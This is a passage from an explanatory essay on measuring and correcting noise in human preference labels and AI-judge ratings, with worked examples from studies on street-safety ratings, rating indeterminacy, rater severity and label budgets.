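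The reliability $R$ has to match both the labels and the target. The model's correlation with one rater's scores is 0.51. Dividing by the square root of the interrater reliability, 0.40, again gives 0.80. Dividing by the square root of the intrarater reliability, 0.75, gives only 0.58, which is too low for the pooled target but correct for the rater's own stable view. A developer who takes the model's correlation with the five-rater average, 0.70, and corrects it with the single-rater reliability of 0.40 gets an impossible correlation of 1.11, but the same error is harder to notice when the result is below 1.

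*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the correction to software that suggests walking routes through streets that feel safe. An AI model describes a street photograph, and a classifier uses the description to label the scene as low, neutral or high risk. To test this system, the researchers collected 3,669 ratings of 494 photographs of Huddersfield, in northern England, across 70 participant sessions. Participants imagined standing in each place and rated how safe they would feel, from 1 to 5.

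The correlation between the classifier's labels and the average ratings was 0.262. Raters disagreed a lot, and two raters of the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average, so even a perfect classifier would have had a correlation well below 1.

To estimate the ceiling, the researchers randomly divided each photograph's raters into two halves, averaged the ratings in each half, and correlated the two sets of averages across the photographs. The mean correlation over 2,000 random splits was 0.356. This is the reliability of an average over only half the raters, so they used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the full average, which came to 0.525.

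The reported ceiling is 0.737, so the classifier achieved about 35% of what was attainable. The square root of 0.525 is actually 0.725, but correcting this raises the share only to 36%. The uncertainty in the correlation matters more, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.169 to 0.334, or about 23% to 46% of the corrected ceiling.

When the researchers compared the classifier with individual ratings instead of averages, the correlation was only 0.125. Parkinson and colleagues put the reliability of a single rating at 0.138, so the ceiling for this comparison is about 0.37, and the classifier reached about a third of it. The correlation with average ratings, 0.262, is about twice as high, but the two results are similar once each is corrected for the reliability of the ratings it used. Wrongly correcting the 0.262 with the single-rating reliability would give 0.71 and make a weak classifier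 look strong.

The classifier reached only 35% of the ceiling, but one participant's ratings would not have done much better. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.138, it correlates at about 0.37 with the pool's average rating, compared with the classifier's corrected correlation of 0.36.

The comparison is rough because the 0.138 uses an average of 7.4 ratings per photograph. Sixteen photographs that every participant was meant to see raise this average, and the rest had only about 5.5 ratings each. Using 5.5 gives a single-rating reliability of about 0.17 and a correlation of about 0.41 between a single rater and the pool. The classifier is probably a slightly worse guide than one passer-by, and a leave-one-out comparison would have put it close to human level.

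Parkinson and colleagues also tested a second version of the software that scored 44% higher on a benchmark of 49 images. Against the Huddersfield ratings it did no better, with a correlation of 0.250. They suggest that some external constraint limits both versions. Noise in the ratings is unlikely to be that constraint, because the two versions correlated with each other at only 0.155, so they were mostly making different mistakes. Given these figures, averaging their standardized predictions would raise the correlation to about 0.34, which would be impossible if noise in the ratings already limited both versions. The benchmark seems a likelier cause, since its images came from elsewhere and also served as the training data.

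The correction also matters when comparing groups that gave different numbers of ratings. The classifier's correlation was 0.261 with the ratings of participants who identified as women or girls, and 0.138 with everyone else's. The first group gave 2,374 ratings and the second 1,263, so the first group's averages were probably less noisy, which would raise the highest correlation the classifier could reach with them. That would explain part of the gap, which could also be due to chance.

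If a developer tests several models against the same labels, the correction divides all their scores by the same number, so their order doesn't change. The correction helps in judging how good a model is in absolute terms and in making comparisons between datasets. It adds no information about the target. Parkinson and colleagues point out that their ceiling concerns agreement with people like their participants, and that some other group might find different streets threatening.

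### When a rater would accept more than one answer

A correction for attenuation assumes that the labels measure the target with noise. A different problem arises when a rater considers several answers reasonable but the form allows only one. For example, a rater asked whether a chatbot's joke is toxic may think it depends on how one takes the joke. The rater still has to choose yes or no, and the label doesn't record the doubt.

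*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects the choice of an AI judge. It compared forced choice, where a rater picks one answer, with response sets, where a rater marks every answer that seems reasonable. A small invented example shows how the best judge can change between the two methods.

Suppose 30% of people call the reply toxic when they have to choose one label. Of the 70% who call it acceptable, 40% would also consider "toxic" a reasonable answer. With response sets, 58% of people would therefore mark "toxic" (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40). If a developer wants to block any reply that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, the filter should block this one.

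Judge X, asked many times, answers "toxic" 30% of the time under forced choice and includes it in 30% of its response sets. For Judge Y, the figures are 45% and 60%. Judge X matches people's forced choices perfectly but would wrongly let the reply through. Judge Y makes the right decision, even though it looks worse in the usual test, which compares forced choices.

Guerdan and colleagues compared two ways of selecting a judge on 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. The judge that looked best by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than the one they selected with response sets. They measured performance by how well a judge decided which outputs to block and how well it estimated the share of outputs with a given property.

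An earlier version with eight judges, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), used existing datasets in which at least three people had rated each item for qualities such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. Each judge rated every item ten times in each format. The judges handled doubtful cases very differently. After rejecting the positive answer for fluency under forced choice, one model had about a 10% chance of still including that answer in a response set, while another had a 53% chance.

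In that version, one standard measure of forced-choice agreement ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first for fluency, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, though, one judge came first on both measures. The project's code repository, lguerdan's *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, includes an example in which the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, comes fourth under forced choice.

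The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to construct the human response sets in these experiments. They assumed a probability that someone who rejected an answer would also have found it reasonable, and varied that probability over the range they had seen in the AI judges. They kept it the same for every item in a task, although people presumably have more doubts about some items than others. The experiments therefore show that the ranking can reverse, but not how often it would with real raters.

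The comparison also favours response sets by design, because the researchers used response sets to define the correct blocking decisions and the correct shares. That definition is right for a filter that should catch anything people could reasonably find toxic. But if a developer wants to know which answer people would give if forced to pick one, the forced choices are the target and Judge X is the better judge. Guerdan and colleagues have shown that a judge can do well on one of these targets and badly on the other.

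Keeping the full distribution of forced choices doesn't solve the problem. In the toxicity example, the developer would know that people split 30 to 70, but not how many of the 70% had doubts. On preference forms, the missing option is usually a tie.

### Adjusting for strict and lenient raters

Differences in strictness between raters can also distort a comparison of models. Suppose two models are equally good, and Ruth scores everything one point lower than Vera. If Ruth rates 80% of the first model's outputs and 20% of the second's, and Vera rates the rest, the first model's average will be 0.6 points lower than the second's.

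A rater-effect model estimates each rater's severity and removes it before comparing the systems. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, used a common version from educational testing, the many-facet Rasch model. It predicts the log-odds that a rater gives an output one score and not the score just below it:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

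Here $\theta_n$ is the quality of output $n$, $\delta_i$ is how hard it is to score well on criterion $i$, such as coherence, and $\rho_j$ is the severity of rater $j$. The threshold $\tau_{jk}$ describes how readily that rater moves up to score $k$. If the other terms add up to 1, a rater with severity 0 chooses the higher of the two scores 73% of the time, and a rater with severity 1 does so 50% of the time.

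The model can separate a rater's strictness from the quality of the outputs only if the raters' work overlaps. If no shared outputs link Ruth and Vera, either directly or through other raters, Ruth's low scores could mean either that she was strict or that she got worse outputs.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to OpenAI's data on summaries of news articles. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several AI models, human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. In the 371 cases where two raters had scored the same summary, their weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy.

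Three of the raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also avoided the ends of the scale, while many of the other raters gave a large share of 7s.

T5 had the highest average raw score among the AI systems, followed by a system trained on the news site's reference summaries and then one trained with human feedback. A statistical model without rater terms ranked the human-feedback system above the one trained on reference summaries. Adding rater terms changed the order even more.

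Severity may not have caused these changes. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, so a strict rater lowered every system's scores by a similar amount, and the raw averages were already fairly balanced. Part of the order also changed before the researchers added any rater terms. Converting scores into log-odds can reorder systems by itself, because it stretches the top of the scale, where most of these scores lay.

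The researchers also had to fit the model separately for each system because a joint version could not be estimated from the data, which makes it harder to know whether the adjusted scores for different systems are on the same scale. The study shows that the choice of statistical model affects the ranking, but without an outside check on the quality of the summaries, it does not show that the adjusted ranking is more accurate.

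Adjusting for rater severity is more promising where raters see different items. In the street-safety study, most participants rated different photographs, so differences in strictness added noise to the averages. A rater-effect model could use the 16 photographs that everyone was meant to see to estimate those differences, which might make the ratings more reliable without collecting more. The adjustment would change preference labels little, because a rater's general leniency cancels out when they compare two items.

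### Judges that disagree with themselves

AI judges add noise of their own. A language model normally samples each word, picking at random from a set of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce a different verdict each time. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each with identical prompts on two benchmarks. The judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its article (SummaC) and which of two AI models did better in a conversation, or whether they tied (MT-Bench).

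The table gives each judge's agreement with itself as Krippendorff's alpha. For SummaC, it also gives balanced accuracy against human labels, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones. Random guessing would score 50% on average.

| | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-agreement, MT-Bench | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
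| Self-agreement, SummaC | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy, one run | 59.1% | 69.8% | 79.4% |
| Accuracy, majority of three runs | 61.4% | 72.3% | 80.6% |
| Accuracy, sampling turned off | 58.4% | 69.3% | 79.2% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier describe the judges as extremely volatile on MT-Bench, where even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. People are not very consistent on such questions either. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 68% of their choices after three days, while the 61.3% implies that two randomly chosen Qwen 3 runs would agree on 61% to 74% of the conversations. The tasks differ, and neither benchmark contains repeat ratings from its human raters, so it is unknown whether the judges were less consistent than people on the same items.

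Turning off sampling makes a judge give the same verdict every time, but it doesn't improve the judge's accuracy. Haldar and Hockenmaier say that it hurts performance, though the drops of 0.2 to 0.7 points are too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between runs. Llama 3.1 is the clearest example, since without sampling it would repeat all its verdicts and still score only 58.4%.

Taking the majority of three runs improved accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Random errors partly cancel out across runs, whereas turning off sampling produces a single fixed verdict, which may not be the one the judge would usually give. Neither method removes a judge's systematic biases.

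A judge's inconsistency therefore limits its score, but a consistent judge can still score poorly. In the random-effects model, a judge with a self-agreement of 0.60 could correlate at no more than 0.77 with the pooled target, even if its average score over many runs matched that target perfectly. Averaging three runs would raise the limit to 0.90. A judge that only counted words would always give the same answer the same score, so it would have no such limit, but it would match the pooled target only to the extent that people prefer longer answers.

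A developer can also correct a judge's score for the judge's own noise by dividing the score by the square roots of both the judge's self-agreement and the labels' reliability. This estimates how well the judge would do with unlimited runs per item. If the developer plans to run the judge only once per item, the estimate is too optimistic, and only the noise in the human labels needs correcting.

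## How to collect and report preference labels

Correcting a judge's score for noise in the human labels requires an estimate of how reliable those labels are. A developer who collected only one label per pair can't calculate this afterwards, because no two people judged the same pair and nobody judged a pair twice. Developers therefore need to plan for extra labels before they start collecting, and which ones are worth paying for depends on the target.

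### A design for each target

| Target | Who judges each pair | What to add | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater's stable preference | The person whose preference matters | Repeats of some pairs after a delay, with the outputs swapped | Intrarater reliability |
| Consensus of a panel | Several people who first answer alone | A discussion, if the raters may have missed something | Whether a second panel reaches the same verdicts |
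| Judgment of the pool | Different people, chosen at random from a stated population | More people, each with a small share of the work | Interrater reliability, for one rater and for the average |

How much a second label helps also depends on the target. In the invented example, one label measures the rater's stable view with a reliability of 0.75, and a second label from the same rater raises this to 0.86. If the target is the pool, a second label from the same rater raises reliability only from 0.40 to 0.46, while one from a new rater raises it to 0.57.

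Panel members should record their own answers before any discussion. Otherwise the developer can't tell whether the discussion helped. In TASTE, discussion did not raise agreement overall.

### How to divide 3,000 labels

Suppose a developer can afford 3,000 labels and the variance shares are those of the invented example: 0.40 shared, 0.35 rater-specific and 0.25 momentary. With $n$ pairs and $k$ raters per pair, the average score over the whole dataset has a variance of

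$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2}{nk} = \frac{0.40}{n} + \frac{0.60}{3{,}000}$$

| Raters per pair | Pairs | Reliability of each pair's label | Variance of the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.40 | 0.00033 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.00060 |
| 5 | 600 | 0.77 | 0.00087 |

The overall average might measure how strongly users prefer a new model to an old one. Its variance comes from the choice of pairs and from the raters. The variance from raters depends only on the total number of labels, but the variance from the choice of pairs shrinks only when the developer adds pairs. For a given number of labels, one rater per pair therefore gives the most precise average. With five raters per pair, the developer would need 7,800 labels to reach the same precision.

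A developer who needs the right answer for each pair, for example for a test set that scores judges pair by pair, should collect fewer pairs and have several raters label each one. Training a reward model usually depends less on each label being right, because the model learns from many similar pairs at once.

If preparing a new pair costs as much as $C$ labels, the best number of raters per pair for estimating the overall average is about $\sqrt{C \times 0.60/0.40}$. For example, if a pair costs as much as six labels because an expert has to write the prompt, the best number is three.

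The formula also assumes that each rater's tastes are unrelated from one pair to the next. When two models are compared, though, some raters may like the new model's style across pairs. Suppose this preference has a variance of 0.05 between raters. If 30 people give 100 labels each, it adds 0.05/30, or 0.0017, to the variance of the average, five times as much as everything else in the one-rater design. If 300 people give ten labels each, it adds 0.00017. The total number of raters can therefore matter more than the number of raters per pair.

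A mixed design keeps most of the precision and still measures reliability. The developer could send 2,000 pairs to one rater each and 200 pairs to four raters each, then use the last 200 labels for repeats. This would estimate the interrater reliability of 0.40 to within about 0.08 and the intrarater reliability of 0.75 to within about 0.06. The overall average's margin of error would grow by about 14%.

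### More items or more raters?

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues had already tested part of this trade-off in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), using nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments, mostly single sentences, that they collected from professional translators. Three translators rated each document, so the researchers could simulate smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings. They calculated how often a repeat study would confirm the direction of every significant difference that the first study had found between translation systems.

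For the same number of ratings, rating each document once consistently gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. Having the same person rate every system's translation of a document also improved stability greatly, roughly doubling it for English to German. Preference labels already have this advantage because one person judges both outputs.

Korn and Welty (2026) gave advice that seems to conflict with this. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, written for Google Research, they argued that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that developers often need more than ten. They also argued that about 1,000 labels can be enough if the developer divides them well.

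Their advice rests on simulations by Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*. The simulator works as follows:

1. It draws several human answers for each item from a distribution fitted to a real dataset.
2. It draws the same number of answers for model A from the same distribution, so A imitates the human pool perfectly.
3. It does the same for model B but disturbs the distribution, so B is worse.
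4. It scores both models against the human answers and tests whether A's lead is larger than chance would produce.

The researchers tried budgets of 100 to 50,000 labels and up to 500 raters per item. Their data covered toxic comments, the safety of chatbot conversations, offensive posts, and tweets about jobs, but included no preferences between two outputs.

The best design depended mainly on the metric used to score the models. Accuracy measures whether a model's most common answer matches the most common human answer. Total variation measures how far the model's whole distribution of answers is from the human one. The table gives the smallest budget that was enough to detect that B was worse, at one fixed level of disturbance.

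| Data | Labels for accuracy | Raters per item | Labels for total variation | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive posts | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets: point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets: job changes | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Accuracy is an average over items, so 3,000 labels usually measure it better when they are spread over more items. Total variation needs a good estimate of the pool's opinion on each item. If 55% of the pool prefers the warmer of two condolence notes and a model predicts 55%, the model has no error. But with a single rater, the measured share is either 0% or 100%, so the model appears to be off by 55 or 45 percentage points.

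The recommended numbers are less certain than the general pattern. A budget of 1,000 labels with 120 raters per item covers only eight comments, and 250 labels with 240 raters per item covers a single tweet. Samples this small can be enough in a simulation where B has the same kind of weakness on every item, but real models are better at some topics than others, and a test with eight items would miss most of that variation.

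Adding raters also doesn't steadily improve the comparison. In one simulation with 2,500 labels, A came out ahead on total variation in 86% of runs with one rater per item, 77% with ten and 87% with 250. Moving from one rater per item to ten could therefore have made the comparison worse.

When the metric is accuracy, the simulation may exaggerate the harm from extra raters. A's chance of scoring higher than B fell from 86% with one rater to 65% with ten, partly because the simulated models also gave ten answers per item, and taking the most common of B's ten answers removed many of its random mistakes. An AI judge that gives one verdict per pair would not benefit in this way.

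Pandita and colleagues did not test their recommendations on newly collected labels because they could not afford to collect them. An earlier study from the same line of work, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found that the smallest sufficient budget ranged from 200 to 10,000 labels across seven datasets, even when the measure of error was the same. A budget of 1,000 labels is therefore a poor guide for any particular project.

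*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a proof by Dorner and Hardt that, under certain assumptions about two-way comparisons, a large enough budget is better spent on labelling new items than on relabelling old ones.

### When the same people rate many items

The original simulator treated each item's raters as new people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) removed this assumption by resampling real raters along with all their answers. One dataset suited this method especially well because the same 123 people had rated all 350 chatbot conversations.

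Tracking which rater gave each label weakened the evidence. With 5,000 labels on those conversations, the probability of seeing such a lead in accuracy by chance rose from 0.019 to 0.045. For toxic comments, which the same people had rated in batches of 20, the smallest number of labels that sufficed when using accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. When the researchers made B's disadvantage smaller, accuracy did not reliably reveal it even with 50,000 labels on the conversations.

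Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item. But in their simulation of the chatbot conversations, every rater judged every item, so adding a rater to each item also added a person to the study. Some of the benefit probably came from having more people. A developer could get that part of the benefit without collecting more labels per item by recruiting more people and giving each of them fewer items.

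### Nine raters for a reliability of 0.80

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) measured how reliability grows with the number of raters. It used 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two chatbot responses. About half of the 94 participants read the responses, and the others heard them in a synthetic voice. Each participant scored the responses to 20 prompts on a slider from 1 to 100, so each response received about nine ratings in each format.

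The average rating had a reliability of 0.806 for audio and 0.738 for text. Running the Spearman–Brown formula backwards from a reliability of 0.80 with nine raters gives the reliability of one:

$$R_1 = \frac{R_k}{k - (k-1)R_k} = \frac{0.80}{9 - 8 \times 0.80} = 0.31$$

In the paper, single-rater reliability is 0.312 for audio and 0.241 for text. Text would therefore need about 13 raters to reach 0.80, compared with six in the invented example, where single-rater reliability is 0.40. Broukhim and colleagues classify the reliability of three or four raters as moderate.

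These figures are for scores of single responses. In such scores, a rater's leniency counts as error, and the difference in quality counts as signal when both responses to one prompt are better than both responses to another. Neither affects a preference between two responses to the same prompt.

Participants also chose between the two responses or called a tie. Krippendorff's alpha for these choices, treated as an ordered scale, was 0.157 for audio and 0.217 for text. If the Spearman–Brown formula roughly applies, nine raters would give a reliability of about 0.63 for audio and 0.71 for text, and reaching 0.80 would take about 22 raters for audio and 15 for text. Nine raters may therefore be too few for preference labels on material like this.

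Some pairs need fewer raters than others. An AI model also scored the responses, and a single human rating picked the same winner as the full panel for 76% to 78% of prompts where the model's two scores were furthest apart, but for only 49% to 52% where they were closest. Broukhim and colleagues suggest two raters for pairs with a wide gap in scores and three for the rest, which cuts the cost of rating the wide-gap pairs by a third.

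*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) also suggests giving more raters to items that are likely to split opinion. But the most polarized items were hard for its models to predict, and the models often underestimated the split. A developer who assigns raters this way should also send a larger panel a random sample of the pairs on which raters are expected to agree, to estimate how many contested pairs the predictions miss.

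### Checking the labels with a second pool

High reliability within one pool doesn't guarantee that another pool would give the same labels. *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) proposes having two pools label the same items and comparing people across them. Its main coefficient, cross-kappa, is

$$\kappa_x = 1 - \frac{d_o}{d_e}$$

Here $d_o$ is the average disagreement between two labels for the same item, one from each pool, and $d_e$ is the same average when the two labels can be for any items. In an example from Unofficial Google Data Science, two pools, each with two people, label four items. Members of different pools disagree on the same item 25% of the time. They disagree 43.75% of the time when the labels can be for any items, so cross-kappa is 1 − 0.25/0.4375, or 0.43.

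A low cross-kappa can mean that raters in the two pools have different preferences or only that individual raters are noisy. To separate the two, a developer can correct for the noise, as with a noisy judge, by dividing the cross-kappa by the square root of each pool's interrater reliability. The result should be close to 1 if both pools come from the same population, but it was 0.60 for the grief counsellors and ordinary users.

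The audio study shows why this check is useful. The readers' panel and the listeners' panel favoured the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts. Noise alone doesn't seem to explain this, because Sheppard's formula predicts agreement on about 73 prompts for panels with the same underlying preferences and reliabilities of roughly 0.63 and 0.71. So labels from people who read the answers may be a poor guide for a voice assistant, even with nine raters per pair.

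A second pool can also consist of experts. Unofficial Google Data Science describes a test of new labelling tools for people who check whether advertisements break Google's policies. People using the old tools agreed with each other more than the experts did. The new tools lowered agreement but brought the group's combined labels much closer to the experts' labels, so choosing tools by interrater reliability alone would have favoured the old ones.

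### What instructions and training change

Instructions and training can raise agreement by preventing mistakes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends clear guidelines, practice rounds with feedback, short tasks and a small pilot study. The researcher should check whether disagreements in the pilot come from unclear instructions or from personal judgment, because clearer wording can fix the first kind.

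Training can also raise agreement by replacing the question with an easier one. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who worked hard to achieve high agreement when sorting television programmes by how violent they were. Their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

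Training raters could likewise make the condolence-note labels more reliable but less informative about what users want. Suppose a developer trains raters to prefer whichever note is shorter and names the deceased. Interrater reliability rises from 0.40 to 0.80, but one trained rater's scores correlate at only 0.34 with one untrained user's. Dividing by √(0.80 × 0.40) gives a correlation of 0.60 between the two pools' averages. One trained rater's scores would then correlate at 0.54 with the users' average, compared with 0.63 for one user's scores. Averaging five raters per pair would raise these correlations to 0.59 for trained raters and 0.88 for users.

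Detailed rules do little harm when the answer is observable, such as whether a response contains a phone number. They are also appropriate when the developer wants raters to apply a fixed policy. For matters of taste, Kraus and Kroll advise against trying to define every concept exhaustively. To check whether the guidelines have narrowed the question, a developer can have untrained users label some of the same pairs and calculate cross-kappa between them and the trained raters.

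### What a dataset should report

Readers can't make these checks without knowing who gave the labels. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 widely cited papers on aligning AI with human values. Only 29 reported the number of raters, and 91% did not specify which group of people the AI should follow.

Of the 94 papers, 29 reported the size of the rater pool, but some of the 94 used no human raters, so the reporting rate among papers that did is higher than 29 in 94. The review also reports that 77% of the papers with human raters omitted the pool size. Both figures can't be right, because if 29 papers were the remaining 23%, about 126 papers would have used human raters, more than the whole sample. The reviewers agreed on this question only 63.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.056. They put their overall agreement at around 85%, but the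 rates they list for 15 questions average 70%. The exact share of papers that omit the pool size is therefore uncertain, but the omission is clearly common.

A preference dataset should state:

- the population the raters represent, how the developer recruited them, and whom it excluded
- the number of people, the number of raters per pair, and the largest share of labels from one person
- the number of repeated judgments and the interval between them
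- the reliability of one rater and of the combined label, as Wong and Paritosh recommend, with the name of the coefficient
- the rule for combining labels, the treatment of ties, and any pairs dropped because raters disagreed
- the instructions, the training and any discussion between raters.

A short entry for the mixed design with 3,000 labels could read: "The raters were 300 adult users of the chatbot, chosen at random from its British accounts, who gave ten labels each. One person judged each of 2,000 pairs, four people judged each of another 200, and the remaining 200 labels were repeat judgments after two weeks. The interrater reliability was 0.40 for one rater and 0.73 for the average of four, and the intrarater reliability was 0.75. The developer averaged the scores and counted a tie as zero."

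The developer should also release the individual labels with an anonymous code for each rater. Pandita and colleagues found few public datasets that had both such codes and enough raters per item to study. The codes let other researchers test whether a few raters dominate the results, or combine the labels for a different target.
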